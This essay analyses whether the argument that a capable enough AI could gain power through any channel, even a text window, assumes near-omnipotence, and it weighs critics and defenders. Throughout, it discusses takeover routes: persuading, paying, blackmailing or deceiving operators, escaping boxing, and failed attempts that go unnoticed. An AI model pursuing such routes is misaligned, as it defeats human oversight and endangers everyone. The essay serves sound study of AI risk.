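# Does the claim that a capable enough AI can gain power through any channel assume a near-omnipotent intelligence?

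## The claim that a capable enough AI can gain power through any channel

The any-channel argument about AI risk is that a sufficiently capable AI could gain overpowering influence through almost any channel it has. A channel is any route by which a system's outputs affect the world, such as an internet connection, a robot arm, or text that a person reads. If text on a screen is enough, then keeping a possibly dangerous AI away from anything important, a precaution that occurs to most people early on, gives little protection.

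The best-known statement of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI smarter than people. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) will kill everyone. In point 2, he writes that any medium-bandwidth channel for affecting the world is enough for a sufficiently intelligent system. Such a system, he says, "will not find it difficult" to bootstrap its way to "overpowering capabilities" that do not depend on human infrastructure.

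Several of those words need unpacking. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries in a given time. To bootstrap is to use a small foothold to get a bigger one, and then a bigger one again. Independence from human infrastructure means that people could no longer stop the system by refusing to run its power stations and chip factories. (Yudkowsky's usual illustration has a system order DNA by email and end up with nanotechnology, but he offers that as a lower bound on what is possible, and the claim does not depend on that one route.)

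He goes further in a note under point 10, writing that anything much smarter than its overseers is a threat at any realistic level of access, and that the ability to "produce outputs that humans look at" is probably enough. This is partly because developers train these systems on terabytes of internet text, so a much smarter system would start out knowing a great deal about the people reading its outputs and about how it came to exist. The word "probably" is his, and he includes no such hedge in point 2.

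"Any channel" is a stronger claim than "any medium-bandwidth channel", though the two are easy to confuse. If a system may only answer yes or no, and only twenty times, it can choose from 2^20 sequences of answers, or about a million. If it can send a single message of a thousand characters, using 26 letters and a space, it can choose from 27^1000 messages, or roughly 10^1431. Nearly all of those messages are gibberish, and having more options does not guarantee that any of them would gain the system power. But if the options are few enough, there may well be none that would. Yudkowsky gives no figure for where "medium" begins.

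Defenders of the argument accept that some channels are too limited to give an AI power. *Real is rich*, an entry from Arbital (an online reference work whose AI articles Yudkowsky mostly wrote), gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon that nobody thinks an AI could use to any controllable effect. The entry also makes an exception for a system that can only report which theorems have proofs in standard set theory. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) grants that developers could make a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection and no human contact, but argues that this would also make it useless. So the claim worth arguing about covers channels wide enough for the system to be of some general use to somebody.

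### The argument in steps

Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, wrote out the wider case for disaster as numbered premises in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an explicit version. Bensinger cites point 2 there in support of one sub-premise, that some early developers will be able to build an AI capable enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position from which it could defeat everyone else if it tried. He does not break the any-channel step down further. It seems to need four premises:

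1. The system has a channel. Some of its outputs reach people or machines outside it.
2. People or machines at the far end can be moved to act. Some possible outputs would get them to do things that serve the system's goals.
3. A sufficiently capable system can find those outputs.
4. A sufficiently capable system can chain such actions together, each one adding to its access or resources, until it holds power that people cannot take back.

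Premise 1 is nearly trivial for any system that anyone would bother to build. Bensinger points out that it applies even when there seems to be no channel. For example, researchers might give a system no output and only inspect its internal workings for useful discoveries. He argues that if they only partly understand what they are looking at, the inspection is itself a channel, because the system could shape what they find. Leaving all the physical work to people doesn't remove the channel either, because then "the humans are the actuators".

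Some everyday evidence supports premise 2. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that an AI could get help from people by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. They mention a language model whose output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, and the users who protested in large numbers when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter them. These cases show that text from a machine can get people to act. They don't show much about whether it can get a particular person to do something forbidden or against their own interests, which a system would often need. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. This comparison is weaker than it looks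 because a jailed boss still has the organisation and reputation he built outside, while an AI that starts with only a text window would have to build both from there.

The case for premise 3 rests on how little anyone knows about the target. In point 36 of his list, Yudkowsky cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs that human brains respond in ways nobody fully understands. He compares us to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner but cannot tell why cold air comes out, because it relies on laws of physics that person has never heard of. Arbital's *rich domain* calls a domain "rich" when its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones and we know of no rule that firmly limits what can happen in it. The scale of richness runs from tic-tac-toe on paper to the real world, with the human brain in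 between.

That supports something weaker than premise 3. Even if nobody can rule out a sentence that would make a careful engineer unlock the door, such a sentence may not exist. *Real is rich* makes the working claim that, for any superintelligence that can do more than report on proofs, we should put the chance that it is "cognitively uncontainable" (that it has strategies we could not foresee) at one in three or higher. That is a serious risk when everyone's life is at stake, but it is a much weaker claim than "will not find it difficult". A strategy we could not foresee might also not work.

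Premise 4 gets less attention than it deserves. Bensinger quotes an argument, from comments on an earlier report on AI risk, that the main bottleneck on decisive advantage is high-quality thinking, because anyone with an internet connection can already obtain money anonymously and hire people without meeting them. On this view, an AI could use messages to get money, money to get helpers, and helpers to get more computers or a laboratory. But the risk of failure compounds with each step. A plan of ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, works about 35% of the time; the steps need to be 99% reliable before the whole plan gets to 90%. MIRI answers that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. Five independent tries at 35% do give about an 88% chance of at least one success. But the tries are independent only if people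 do not notice the first failure and react to it, so MIRI's answer also requires the AI to be able to fail without being noticed.

"Sufficiently" appears in premises 3 and 4 and can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, for every channel, some level of capability would be enough. This is hard to deny for most channels, but it is rather uninformative because the required level can rise without limit as the channel narrows. On the stronger reading, a single level of capability is enough for every channel of at least medium bandwidth. Point 2 seems to be the stronger reading. Even then, the argument is a practical warning only if developers are going to build systems at that level. Bensinger acknowledges this when he says his premise could fail if no amount of intelligence provides a way to take over the world, or if early systems are not smart enough to use the ways that exist.

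Defenders also have no tidy definition of the level they mean. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* admits that an AI could be "sufficiently powerful" along several different dimensions, so there is no neat set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Understanding people well enough to manipulate them is one candidate, and being better than people at everything is a very different one.

### Skill, access and superintelligence

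Two distinctions prevent a good deal of confusion here. Capability is what a system can do by its own skill. Its affordances are the access, tools, permissions and resources that it has been given. A model in a sealed test and the same model with a web browser and a bank account are equal in capability and very unequal in affordances. In these terms, the any-channel argument is that enough capability turns small affordances into large ones. (Usage varies. In the note under point 10 Yudkowsky speaks of "intelligence*capability", as if multiplying two quantities, and there "capability" seems to mean something closer to affordances.)

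The other distinction is between superintelligence and godhood. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a usage familiar since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This definition does not imply omniscience or omnipotence. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes more exactly what lies between human ability and those extremes. A system is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It need not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you should not expect to know that its guess is too low. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best one you can think of.

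Efficiency is measured relative to people, so an AI could be efficient at a task and still be unable to do it. A perfect chess player who starts without a queen may still lose to a decent amateur, even while playing better moves than any spectator could suggest. So someone can accept that a superintelligence would be efficient in every domain and still doubt that it could gain control of the world through a text window.

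Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, complain that people often implicitly treat the power of a superintelligence as practically unbounded. They argue that some things, probably including parts of human behaviour, are impossible to predict reliably at any level of intelligence, and that this could make people harder to manipulate. One reader, commenting on a copy of the post, objected that it merges the question of whether an AI would be omniscient with the question of whether it would be far beyond us. The reader's example was an AI that did the work of ten trillion very clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, which would be far beyond us without being omniscient. The reader is right that these questions are separate, but the any-channel argument also depends on whether being far beyond us is enough to gain power through any channel.

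### What follows if the argument is right

Engineers usually make things safe by trying them, watching them fail and fixing them. Yudkowsky's point 3 is that this stops working at what he calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but after a bad enough error with a strong one, nobody is left to correct it. He counts several abilities as enough to make a system this dangerous, including the ability to manipulate people over any two-way channel.

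In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places the first critical try at the first point, if there is one, at which an AI could take over if it tried. Until then people are safe because the system can't take over, and afterwards they are relying on its motives. He notes that people still learn from failures short of the final one, such as catching an AI in an unsuccessful attempt, and that they sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower. On his account the real worry is a separate claim, that practice on weaker systems will not teach enough about stronger ones. He also stresses that the critical point depends on the strength of the rest of the world, including its defences and its other AI systems, as well as on the AI's skill.

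If the any-channel argument holds, the critical moment comes as soon as a capable enough system has an ordinary channel to people, whatever else its developers have withheld. They could not delay it by keeping the system off the internet and extending its access slowly as trust grows. Yudkowsky concludes that isolating an AI from the outside world, which the field calls boxing, "can only work on relatively weak AGIs", because the people who operate the box are not secure. Safety would then have to come from what the system is disposed to do, or from a decision not to build it. If the argument fails, or holds only at a level of capability that no one is going to reach, then limits on access are real protection and developers would be foolish to neglect them.

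The near-omnipotence objection is that the argument works only for an AI that can do almost anything, and that the phrase "sufficiently capable" hides this assumption. If so, the argument supports no conclusion about the systems people are likely to build.

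## Who says the argument assumes near-omnipotence, and why

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made an early version of the objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed in 2015. Davis lists several assumptions that he thinks Bostrom relies on without justifying them, including that large intelligence "entails virtual omnipotence". In Bostrom's scenarios, he writes, there seems to be essentially no limit to what a superintelligence can do just by being superintelligent. In those scenarios, it very quickly gains technology, social skills and powers of manipulation far beyond anything that existed before, and it easily outsmarts eight billion people who don't want to be enslaved.

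Davis thinks the assumption is clearest in the benefits Bostrom promises if all goes well. Bostrom says a friendly superintelligence would virtually eliminate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and would end war if it ruled alone. Davis calls these prophecies "messianic".

Davis also questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom points to the fairly small increase in brain size that gave humanity its great power over nature. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might stand to us as an elephant does to a mouse. This objection differs from the one about omnipotence, because someone could accept that intelligence reliably brings power and still deny that it brings unlimited power.

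MIRI answered in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Bostrom never claims omnipotence. It argued that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited in important ways, and that an AI could have the same kind of advantage over us without being magical. This is a fair report of what Bostrom wrote, but Davis's charge is about what the scenarios need, and they could depend on near-omnipotence without Bostrom saying so. The chimpanzee comparison also supports the any-channel argument less than it supports the general worry about AI, because humans got the better of chimpanzees with hands, weapons and numbers, not by sending them messages.

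Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, criticises the argument more broadly in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. His institute, the Internet Governance Project (2024), described an earlier version of the paper as exposing three linked fallacies. Two are the beliefs that a machine can have general intelligence of the human kind and that it will have human-like goals, including self-preservation. The other concerns the power of "superior calculating intelligence", and calling it a fallacy amounts to the near-omnipotence objection. According to Georgia Tech's summary (2026), Mueller argues that an AI could escape human control only if it had robots or something similar to act for it, a power source, and the infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre has none of these and would need people to intervene. He adds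 that the laws of physics limit how big a machine can be and how much it can compute.

Some of Mueller's objections miss the any-channel argument. Its defenders agree that the AI would need human help, but claim it would get that help by asking, paying or deceiving people. To refute them, Mueller would have to show that people would not help. The appeal to physics is also weak, because physical limits can be far above human abilities. MIRI's reply to Davis quotes Bostrom's estimate that a speed-up of at least a million times over the human brain is physically possible. Mueller's point about infrastructure is better. Yudkowsky claims that the system reaches capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure, but an AI that has to persuade people to keep the power stations running still depends on it.

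### Ball's argument from the limits of intelligence

Dean Ball gives the fullest recent statement of the objection in *2023* (2026), an essay in his newsletter on AI policy. He strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within the next decade, but he questions how much those machines could do with their intelligence alone.

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from observed data. The smarter of two observers finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds the same pattern from less data. Intelligence in this sense is different from knowledge. Ball says Aristotle was surely more intelligent than him, but that he would beat Aristotle in a modern physics or biology exam. He then asks the reader to imagine that Aristotle, in ancient Greece, raises a baby certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1,000. Ball strongly doubts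 that the child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because most interesting facts about the universe do not follow from first principles.

(Ball says that Yudkowsky would expect the child to succeed. His evidence is a remark of Yudkowsky's that people facing a superintelligence would be like the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. That remark is about how far behind we would be. It does not commit Yudkowsky to any view about what a genius could work out without instruments or books.)

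Ball argues that knowledge comes from experiments and organisations rather than from thinking hard. Experiments, in which he includes business start-ups as well as laboratory work, take time and often a lot of money. He holds that no amount of intelligence removes the need for them, partly because some complex systems cannot be predicted faster than they unfold. His example of an organisation is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Some of what TSMC knows is secret by law, and some has never been written down and could not be, because no single employee knows it all. He credits the general point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among many people and cannot be gathered in one place.

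Ball then applies this to a takeover, which he says would involve many steps that require capital, contact with systems that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict, knowledge that people deliberately hide, and procedures with human oversight built in. These obstacles together, rather than any one alone, convince him that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) would fail even without AI-specific safeguards.

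How much the combination adds depends on whether the obstacles are independent. If they were, an AI with an even chance of getting past each of the four would get past all of them only about 6% of the time. But three of the obstacles (capital, secrets and oversight) consist largely of people who might say no, so an AI would tend to get past all three or fail at all three, depending on how persuasive it was. In the extreme case where getting past all four depends on persuasion alone, the AI's chance is close to 50%. Ball's case is therefore strong against an AI that is good at science and clumsy with people, but weaker against the skilled manipulator that the any-channel argument is about.

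The high-IQ baby analogy has a similar weakness, because a baby starts without humanity's accumulated knowledge. The blogger alont grants Ball that superintelligence is not omniscience, but points out in *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* that an AI would start with much of what humanity has already learned. The analogy still works for anything that nobody has found out yet, or that only TSMC's engineers know.

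The objection that an AI would need to run experiments holds up best. An AI with only a text window could ask people to run them, so this need doesn't make a takeover impossible, but it does make one slower and involves people who may notice what they are being asked to build. MIRI conceded something similar in a footnote to its reply to Davis, saying that if a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build one may matter more than how fast the AI thinks, and people would then find it easier to monitor the AI's progress.

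Persuasion also depends partly on trial and error. No matter how much a system has learned about people in general, it may need several attempts to persuade a particular cautious engineer, and the engineer can walk away after the first.

### The falling apple and the mail-order proteins

Ball admits that hardly anyone in AI safety would literally say that a superintelligence could "do anything", but he complains that many people in the field are too ready to make claims about what it could do without working out the details. His two examples, both from Yudkowsky, are that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few frames of a falling apple, and that it could take over the world by devising a DNA or RNA sequence that starts off molecular nanotechnology (machinery built to order at the scale of molecules).

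Both examples have roots in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars start to flicker, sending one bit per second. People work out that the flickers encode frames of a video from slow, rather dim beings outside our universe who are running it as a simulation. Each frame is 4,194,304 bits and takes about seven weeks to arrive, and the frames are ten years apart. By the third frame, physicists have a workable theory of the senders' physics.

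Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" (one that revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires) watching a falling apple through a webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. He adds that it might not favor this hypothesis over Newton's mechanics, but would be directly considering it. Ball's paraphrase omits that qualification.

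The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, criticised the passage in detail in 2023. He takes it to mean that the AI would assign general relativity a decent probability, though he acknowledges that other readings are possible. His main argument is that the pictures don't contain the necessary evidence. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. On video, two apples fall side by side without drifting together, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. To get Newton's theory from this, the AI would have to suppose that an off-screen object is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. A constant force from the ground, or a camera inside an accelerating spaceship, would fit the video just as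 well. The evidence that favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's came from precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the sun.

The rule for updating on evidence makes it clear why more intelligence does not help here:

(odds of Einstein over Newton after the video) = (odds before) × P(video | Einstein) / P(video | Newton)

At the precision of a webcam, both theories predict the same video, so the last fraction is almost exactly 1 and the odds stay where they were. A smarter observer will calculate the fraction more accurately, but it will still be 1. A longer video does not change this, and titotal compares it to taking a picture with a better camera in a dark room with the lens cap on. (He also reveals at the end that his own apple and grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained no relativity at all.)

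Yudkowsky's literal wording is still defensible, because titotal refutes the reading in which the apple shows something impressive about power. The equations of general relativity are short, and a mind that worked through simple theories in order might well reach them early. But an AI that has relativity on a long list of theories, with no reason to prefer it to the others near it, cannot build anything that depends on its being true, so the literal claim has little to do with power.

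At the end of the same story, the humans persuade their simulators to give them internet access, work out the other universe's version of protein folding, send orders to laboratories, and pay some "unsuspecting schmuck" to mix the vials that arrive in the mail. The proteins assemble themselves into simple nanomachines, which build better ones. This takes three days for the simulators and half a billion years for the humans.

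Those numbers make the humans about sixty billion times faster than the beings they outwit. At Bostrom's millionfold speed-up, three days would be worth only about 8,000 years of thinking. The story therefore gives them an advantage about 60,000 times larger than the one MIRI relied on in answering Davis. That is acceptable in a story, but a reader who concludes from it that mail-order nanotechnology is easy for anything smarter than us has accepted a premise that is hard to distinguish from omnipotence.

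Even so, the humans in the story don't do it by thought alone, because they read the senders' physics papers and use the senders' laboratories. The most doubtful part seems to be that their design works the first time. Practical methods for simulating molecules approximate some of the weak forces between them, and small errors can determine whether a tiny part holds together. Somebody who has never tested a design has no good way to tell which approximations matter. However, part of the story has come true sooner than most people expected. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins very accurately, though it learned from a huge collection of structures that laboratories had determined by experiment.

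Ball says that he disagrees with the nanotechnology claim more fundamentally than with Yudkowsky's call for governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres. If he believed that an AI could get from today's knowledge to finished nanotechnology more or less overnight, he would support a ban on AI development too. Both men think that superintelligence is coming and that it would be catastrophic if an AI could go from thinking to building fast enough, but they disagree about whether thinking can speed up building that much.

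Defenders can reply that neither example is needed. A reader commenting under Ball's essay says that the takeover in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, relied on "basically normal politicking, industrial buildouts, and bioweapons", with no vastly superhuman abilities. This is a good defense of the general worry about AI, but it weakens the any-channel argument, because the more ordinary the route to power, the more access and resources an AI needs before it can start. Politicking takes access to politicians, and an industrial build-out takes factories. Nanotechnology by email was an attractive example because the AI needed so little to begin with.

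### Exaggeration, circularity and untestability

People who say the argument assumes a near-omnipotent AI may be making any of three charges, and answering one may not answer the others.

Davis and Mueller, and Ball for most of his essay, say the argument exaggerates because no system anyone is likely to build will have the abilities it requires. Evidence about how much clever people can achieve with messages alone, and how often complicated plans work without a trial run, can count for or against this claim. If the claim is right, the any-channel argument is false of real systems, though it might still be true of imaginary ones.

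The charge of circularity is that "sufficiently capable" means only "capable enough to succeed". If so, the claim is true but uninformative. Ball also makes this charge when he describes a "tautological pattern" in how AI safety people think, in which a superintelligence will of course be able to do something because "it's superintelligence". To answer the charge, a defender has to say what the required ability is without mentioning the takeover it is supposed to explain, and measurements of real systems would not be an answer.

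Calling the claim untestable is a complaint about evidence. If an AI fails to talk its way out of a test, a defender can say that it wasn't capable enough, and can say the same of the next one. Yudkowsky comes close to inviting this complaint in *That Alien Message*, where he writes that he would like to say that not even a superintelligence could come close to using its data efficiently, but that he doesn't trust his ability to set limits on such a mind. He still makes a judgement, adding that he would bet money on this limit at odds that weren't too extreme. A claim can be untestable without being circular. For example, "There is a sentence that would make you open this door" is meaningful, even though no number of failed sentences would disprove it.

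Critics often charge that the claim is both exaggerated and circular, but both charges can't be right about the same reading, because a statement that is true by definition can't be an overstatement. Ball's two complaints work better as a dilemma. Either "sufficiently capable" means a definite level of ability, and defenders must give some reason to think that this level is high enough and that developers will reach it, or it doesn't, and the claim is empty. Davis needs only the first half of this dilemma, so MIRI's answer that Bostrom never says "omnipotent" does little to address his objection, since he can drop the word and still ask how much power the scenarios require.

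### Forecasts and design standards

Yudkowsky does use the word "omnipotent" in one place, but for a different purpose. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an Arbital entry last updated in 2016, he asks developers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the program would then do something terrible, he says, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely it is that the AI will ever have such powers. He compares them to NASA engineers who discover that a certain alignment of four planets would make their code crash and a rocket explode. The engineers would fix the code even if the alignment were a century away, because a crash in that case shows that they have handled some more general case wrongly.

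This is a standard for design, not a prediction that any AI will be omnipotent. Yudkowsky argues that it is hard to be very confident about the upper limit of an advanced system's power, so we should not let its safety rest on a guess about that limit. He also calls it "a reasonable project" to estimate what the system can really do, and would use such estimates in a second line of defence. For example, developers who have designed an AI not to want unapproved contact with the outside world might also put it inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the design has failed.

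Davis's own safety proposal is the kind of plan the test is meant to catch. He suggests building an off switch into the machine where it cannot reach it, perhaps one that sets off a small grenade, so that the computer "probably cannot find out the details". Under Yudkowsky's standard, this would be acceptable as a backup but not as the main protection, because it depends on the AI not finding something out. One can agree with Yudkowsky about this and with Davis about omnipotence, because refusing to risk everyone's life on "probably" does not require believing that the machine is omnipotent.

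Among the critics, Davis, Mueller and Ball mostly do not mistake the design standard for a forecast. Davis was writing about what Bostrom said would happen, and Ball's nanotechnology example comes from an article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky offered it as a danger that governments should act on. Critics and defenders could both accept one way of reasoning from unlimited intelligence. *The Power of Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability within the laws of physics, so anything it cannot do is also beyond every weaker system. We can use this definition to find limits on what any AI could do, but not to predict how close a real AI would come to them.

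Defenders of the argument are more likely to confuse advice with prediction. When the stakes are high and the AI's limits are unknown, it is good advice not to rely on the AI being unable to do something. But this ignorance does not support a prediction that the AI will be able to do it. Point 2 of *AGI Ruin* is such a prediction, while Arbital's one-in-three figure for strategies we could not foresee supports only the advice.

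The difference between a design standard and a forecast matters when nobody knows how to meet the standard. Yudkowsky asks why a developer whose program fails the omnipotence test would not "write different code instead". Developers train today's systems on data and do not write their dispositions line by line, so there may be no different code to write. They must then either not build the system or rely on a second line of defence, such as limited access, monitoring and off switches. How well these safeguards work depends on what the system could actually do under them, so an argument for a ban needs a forecast of the system's abilities as well as the design standard.

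## Whether "sufficiently capable" makes the claim circular

If "sufficiently capable" means only "capable enough to succeed", as Ball's complaint about a "tautological pattern" suggests, then the claim that a sufficiently capable AI can gain power through any channel is true by definition. It holds even for channels through which nothing could ever gain power, because it doesn't imply that any system is capable enough.

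Defenders might mean something more substantial, though, and there are four claims that people on both sides tend to run together:

- **A.** For each channel, some level of capability is enough to gain power through it.
- **B.** A single level of capability is enough for every channel.
- **C.** That level is physically attainable.
- **D.** Systems that people will build reach that level.

The practical conclusion that developers can't protect themselves by limiting an AI's access requires D, and A alone is not enough to establish it.

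Even if for every channel there is some level of capability that is enough to gain power through it, there may be no single level that is enough for all channels. The required levels might keep rising from one channel to the next, just as every whole number has a bigger one and none is the biggest. A single level would be enough if there were only a few kinds of channel and extra capability never made an AI worse at using them, because we could then take the highest of the required levels. Yudkowsky's restriction to medium-bandwidth channels helps because it excludes the channels whose required levels might have no upper limit.

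B doesn't imply C, because the required level of capability may be beyond any machine. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute a function that no ordinary computer program can compute, such as one that tells you of every program whether it will eventually stop. These limits would make C false if the required level were close to omnipotence. They are a much weaker objection if the level is lower, and neither seems to prevent a machine from talking a technician into something. Fox also warns that computer scientists have a poor record when they predict that machines will never do something, as they once did about beating a top professional at Go.

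And C doesn't give D. As far as anyone knows, physics allows a bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland, but nobody is going to build one. (Plenty of people are trying to build more capable AI, so D is a good deal more plausible than the bridge. It still needs its own evidence.)

It is easy to argue that some level of capability might be enough and then conclude, without noticing, that someone will build a machine that has it. A sceptic who can't rule out a sentence that would make him unlock a door has granted, at most, the first claim, and only for this channel. This leaves open what the level is, whether a machine could reach it, and whether anyone will build that machine.

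Critics can make the opposite mistake of thinking that refuting B would make people safe. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on every channel. The systems people build could still gain power through the channels they are actually given, even if some narrower channel would have contained them.

### Channels that would defeat any intelligence

A sounds so modest that it may seem true by definition, but it has counterexamples.

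In Connect Four, the player who moves first can force a win. A superintelligence that moves second against somebody who has memorised the winning strategy will lose every game. If an AI's only channel were its moves in this game, and it had to win to go free, no level of capability would be enough.

Suppose that an AI may give one yes-or-no answer a day. Over a year it can choose from 2^365 sequences of answers, or nearly 10^110, but how much power this gives it depends on what people do with the answers. If they only ever ask whether it will rain tomorrow, each answer decides whether they take an umbrella, and no sequence of answers would give the AI control of the world. If they ask which of two drugs to test or which of two candidates to hire, the AI can influence about 7,300 decisions in twenty years, and the claim that it could gain power through this channel looks much more plausible.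 The AI could also try to spell out a message, but even if its operators agreed to read the answers as a code for letters, a thousand characters would take about 13 years.

In general, the operators' habits determine the outcome of each possible sequence of answers. If none of those outcomes gives the AI power, a smarter AI won't gain power either, because greater intelligence only helps it choose among the same outcomes.

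Lack of information can have the same effect. In an online dispute about whether an AI could design nanotechnology without doing experiments, one sceptic imagined holding some number of fingers behind his back and giving ten thousand brilliant people a billion years to think before they made one guess at the number. They could beat chance slightly by considering which numbers people like to pick, but if he rolled a die to decide, they would be right only one time in six. Yudkowsky accepts the principle in point 1 of his list on MIRI's site, where he says that there are theoretical upper bounds on how much anything can learn from evidence, since each bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the hypotheses. He adds that these bounds seem very high. That is fair for an AI that has read most of the internet, but the people guessing the die roll have no information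 about its result.

Capability can have little to do with success, as when guessing a phone's random four-digit PIN. Even the best possible mind has only a one-in-a-thousand chance if the phone locks after ten wrong guesses, while a simple program that tries every PIN will eventually get in if the phone never locks.

So A is false unless its defenders put some limit on the channels, which means it isn't a tautology, since a tautology can't have counterexamples. Defenders do accept limits, as Arbital did with the pebble and the Moon. They may also object that these cases are artificial, since an AI could bribe a real opponent at Connect Four, and the man with his hand behind his back may be standing in front of a mirror. This is a good objection, but it depends on real situations offering such extra channels, and a particular one might not. Anybody who makes it is therefore no longer treating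 A as true by definition. A becomes circular only if its defender refuses to let anything count against it, for example by saying that a channel nobody could use to gain power isn't really a channel.

### Intelligence and "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson traced the problem to the word "intelligence". In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagines that somebody discovers the basics of a general theory of betterness. This person uses it to improve his health, wealth and work habits, and then to improve the theory. After several rounds he is so good at business, politics or designing weapons that he can take over the world. Hanson expects readers to find this silly, since we have little reason to think such a theory exists. He says that people who worry about an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly uses its intelligence to make itself smarter, tell a very similar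 story. In his view, they mean little more by "intelligence" than being better at mental tasks in general.

Hanson thinks a smart person or company has many useful abilities, rather than a single underlying ability called intelligence. Making something smarter therefore means improving many of them, which is rarely quick or easy. He makes an exception for removing a handicap, as when a drug wears off and someone can suddenly think clearly again.

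Hanson was writing about how fast an AI could improve, but his point also raises a problem for B. If capability consists of many separate skills, we can't always rank two systems, and the "level" that is enough for every channel has to be a list of minimums, one for persuasion, one for hacking and so on. A system might be far above the minimum in mathematics and below it in persuasion.

Human mental abilities are more closely related than Hanson's heap implies. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use this correlation to estimate a general factor, which they call *g*. The correlation is an empirical finding that could have turned out otherwise, so calling a person intelligent makes a factual claim about them. But *g* describes differences among people, who all have much the same kind of brain, so it doesn't show that a machine's skills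 will rise together.

Some researchers have deliberately defined intelligence in terms of success. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses this as a candidate for a universal definition. Legg and Hutter deliberately don't list the skills involved, and treat intelligence as the "effect" of whatever capacities an agent has. They contrast this with a statement signed by 52 experts, which describes intelligence as a general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly. The experts' description leaves open whether intelligent people get what they want, while Legg and Hutter's definition seems to settle that question.

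It doesn't close the question for any particular goal, though, and their formula shows why:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the intelligence of an agent π. The sum runs over all environments μ with computable rules, each of which defines a goal through rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, which can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most of the score.

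An environment that takes 300 bits to describe can therefore add at most 2^−300, or about 5 × 10^−91, to an agent's score. A world that contains a particular laboratory, with its own staff, locks and rules, would presumably take far more than 300 bits. An agent could fail completely to escape that laboratory and still have a score indistinguishable from the best possible. The definition guarantees that intelligent agents succeed on average over an enormous range of mostly simple worlds, but whether one of them would succeed in our world through a text window is still an empirical question.

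Even the best possible agent can lose often. Under this measure, Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest score by definition, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes AIXI as converging to optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so. In a game from Legg and Hutter's paper, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which is still wrong half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round. Guessing at random earns an average of 33 cents, so no amount of intelligence can add more than 17 cents a round to that. Intelligence helps more if the coins are biased, because then there is something to learn. AIXI also fails C, because it relies on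 K, which no program can compute.

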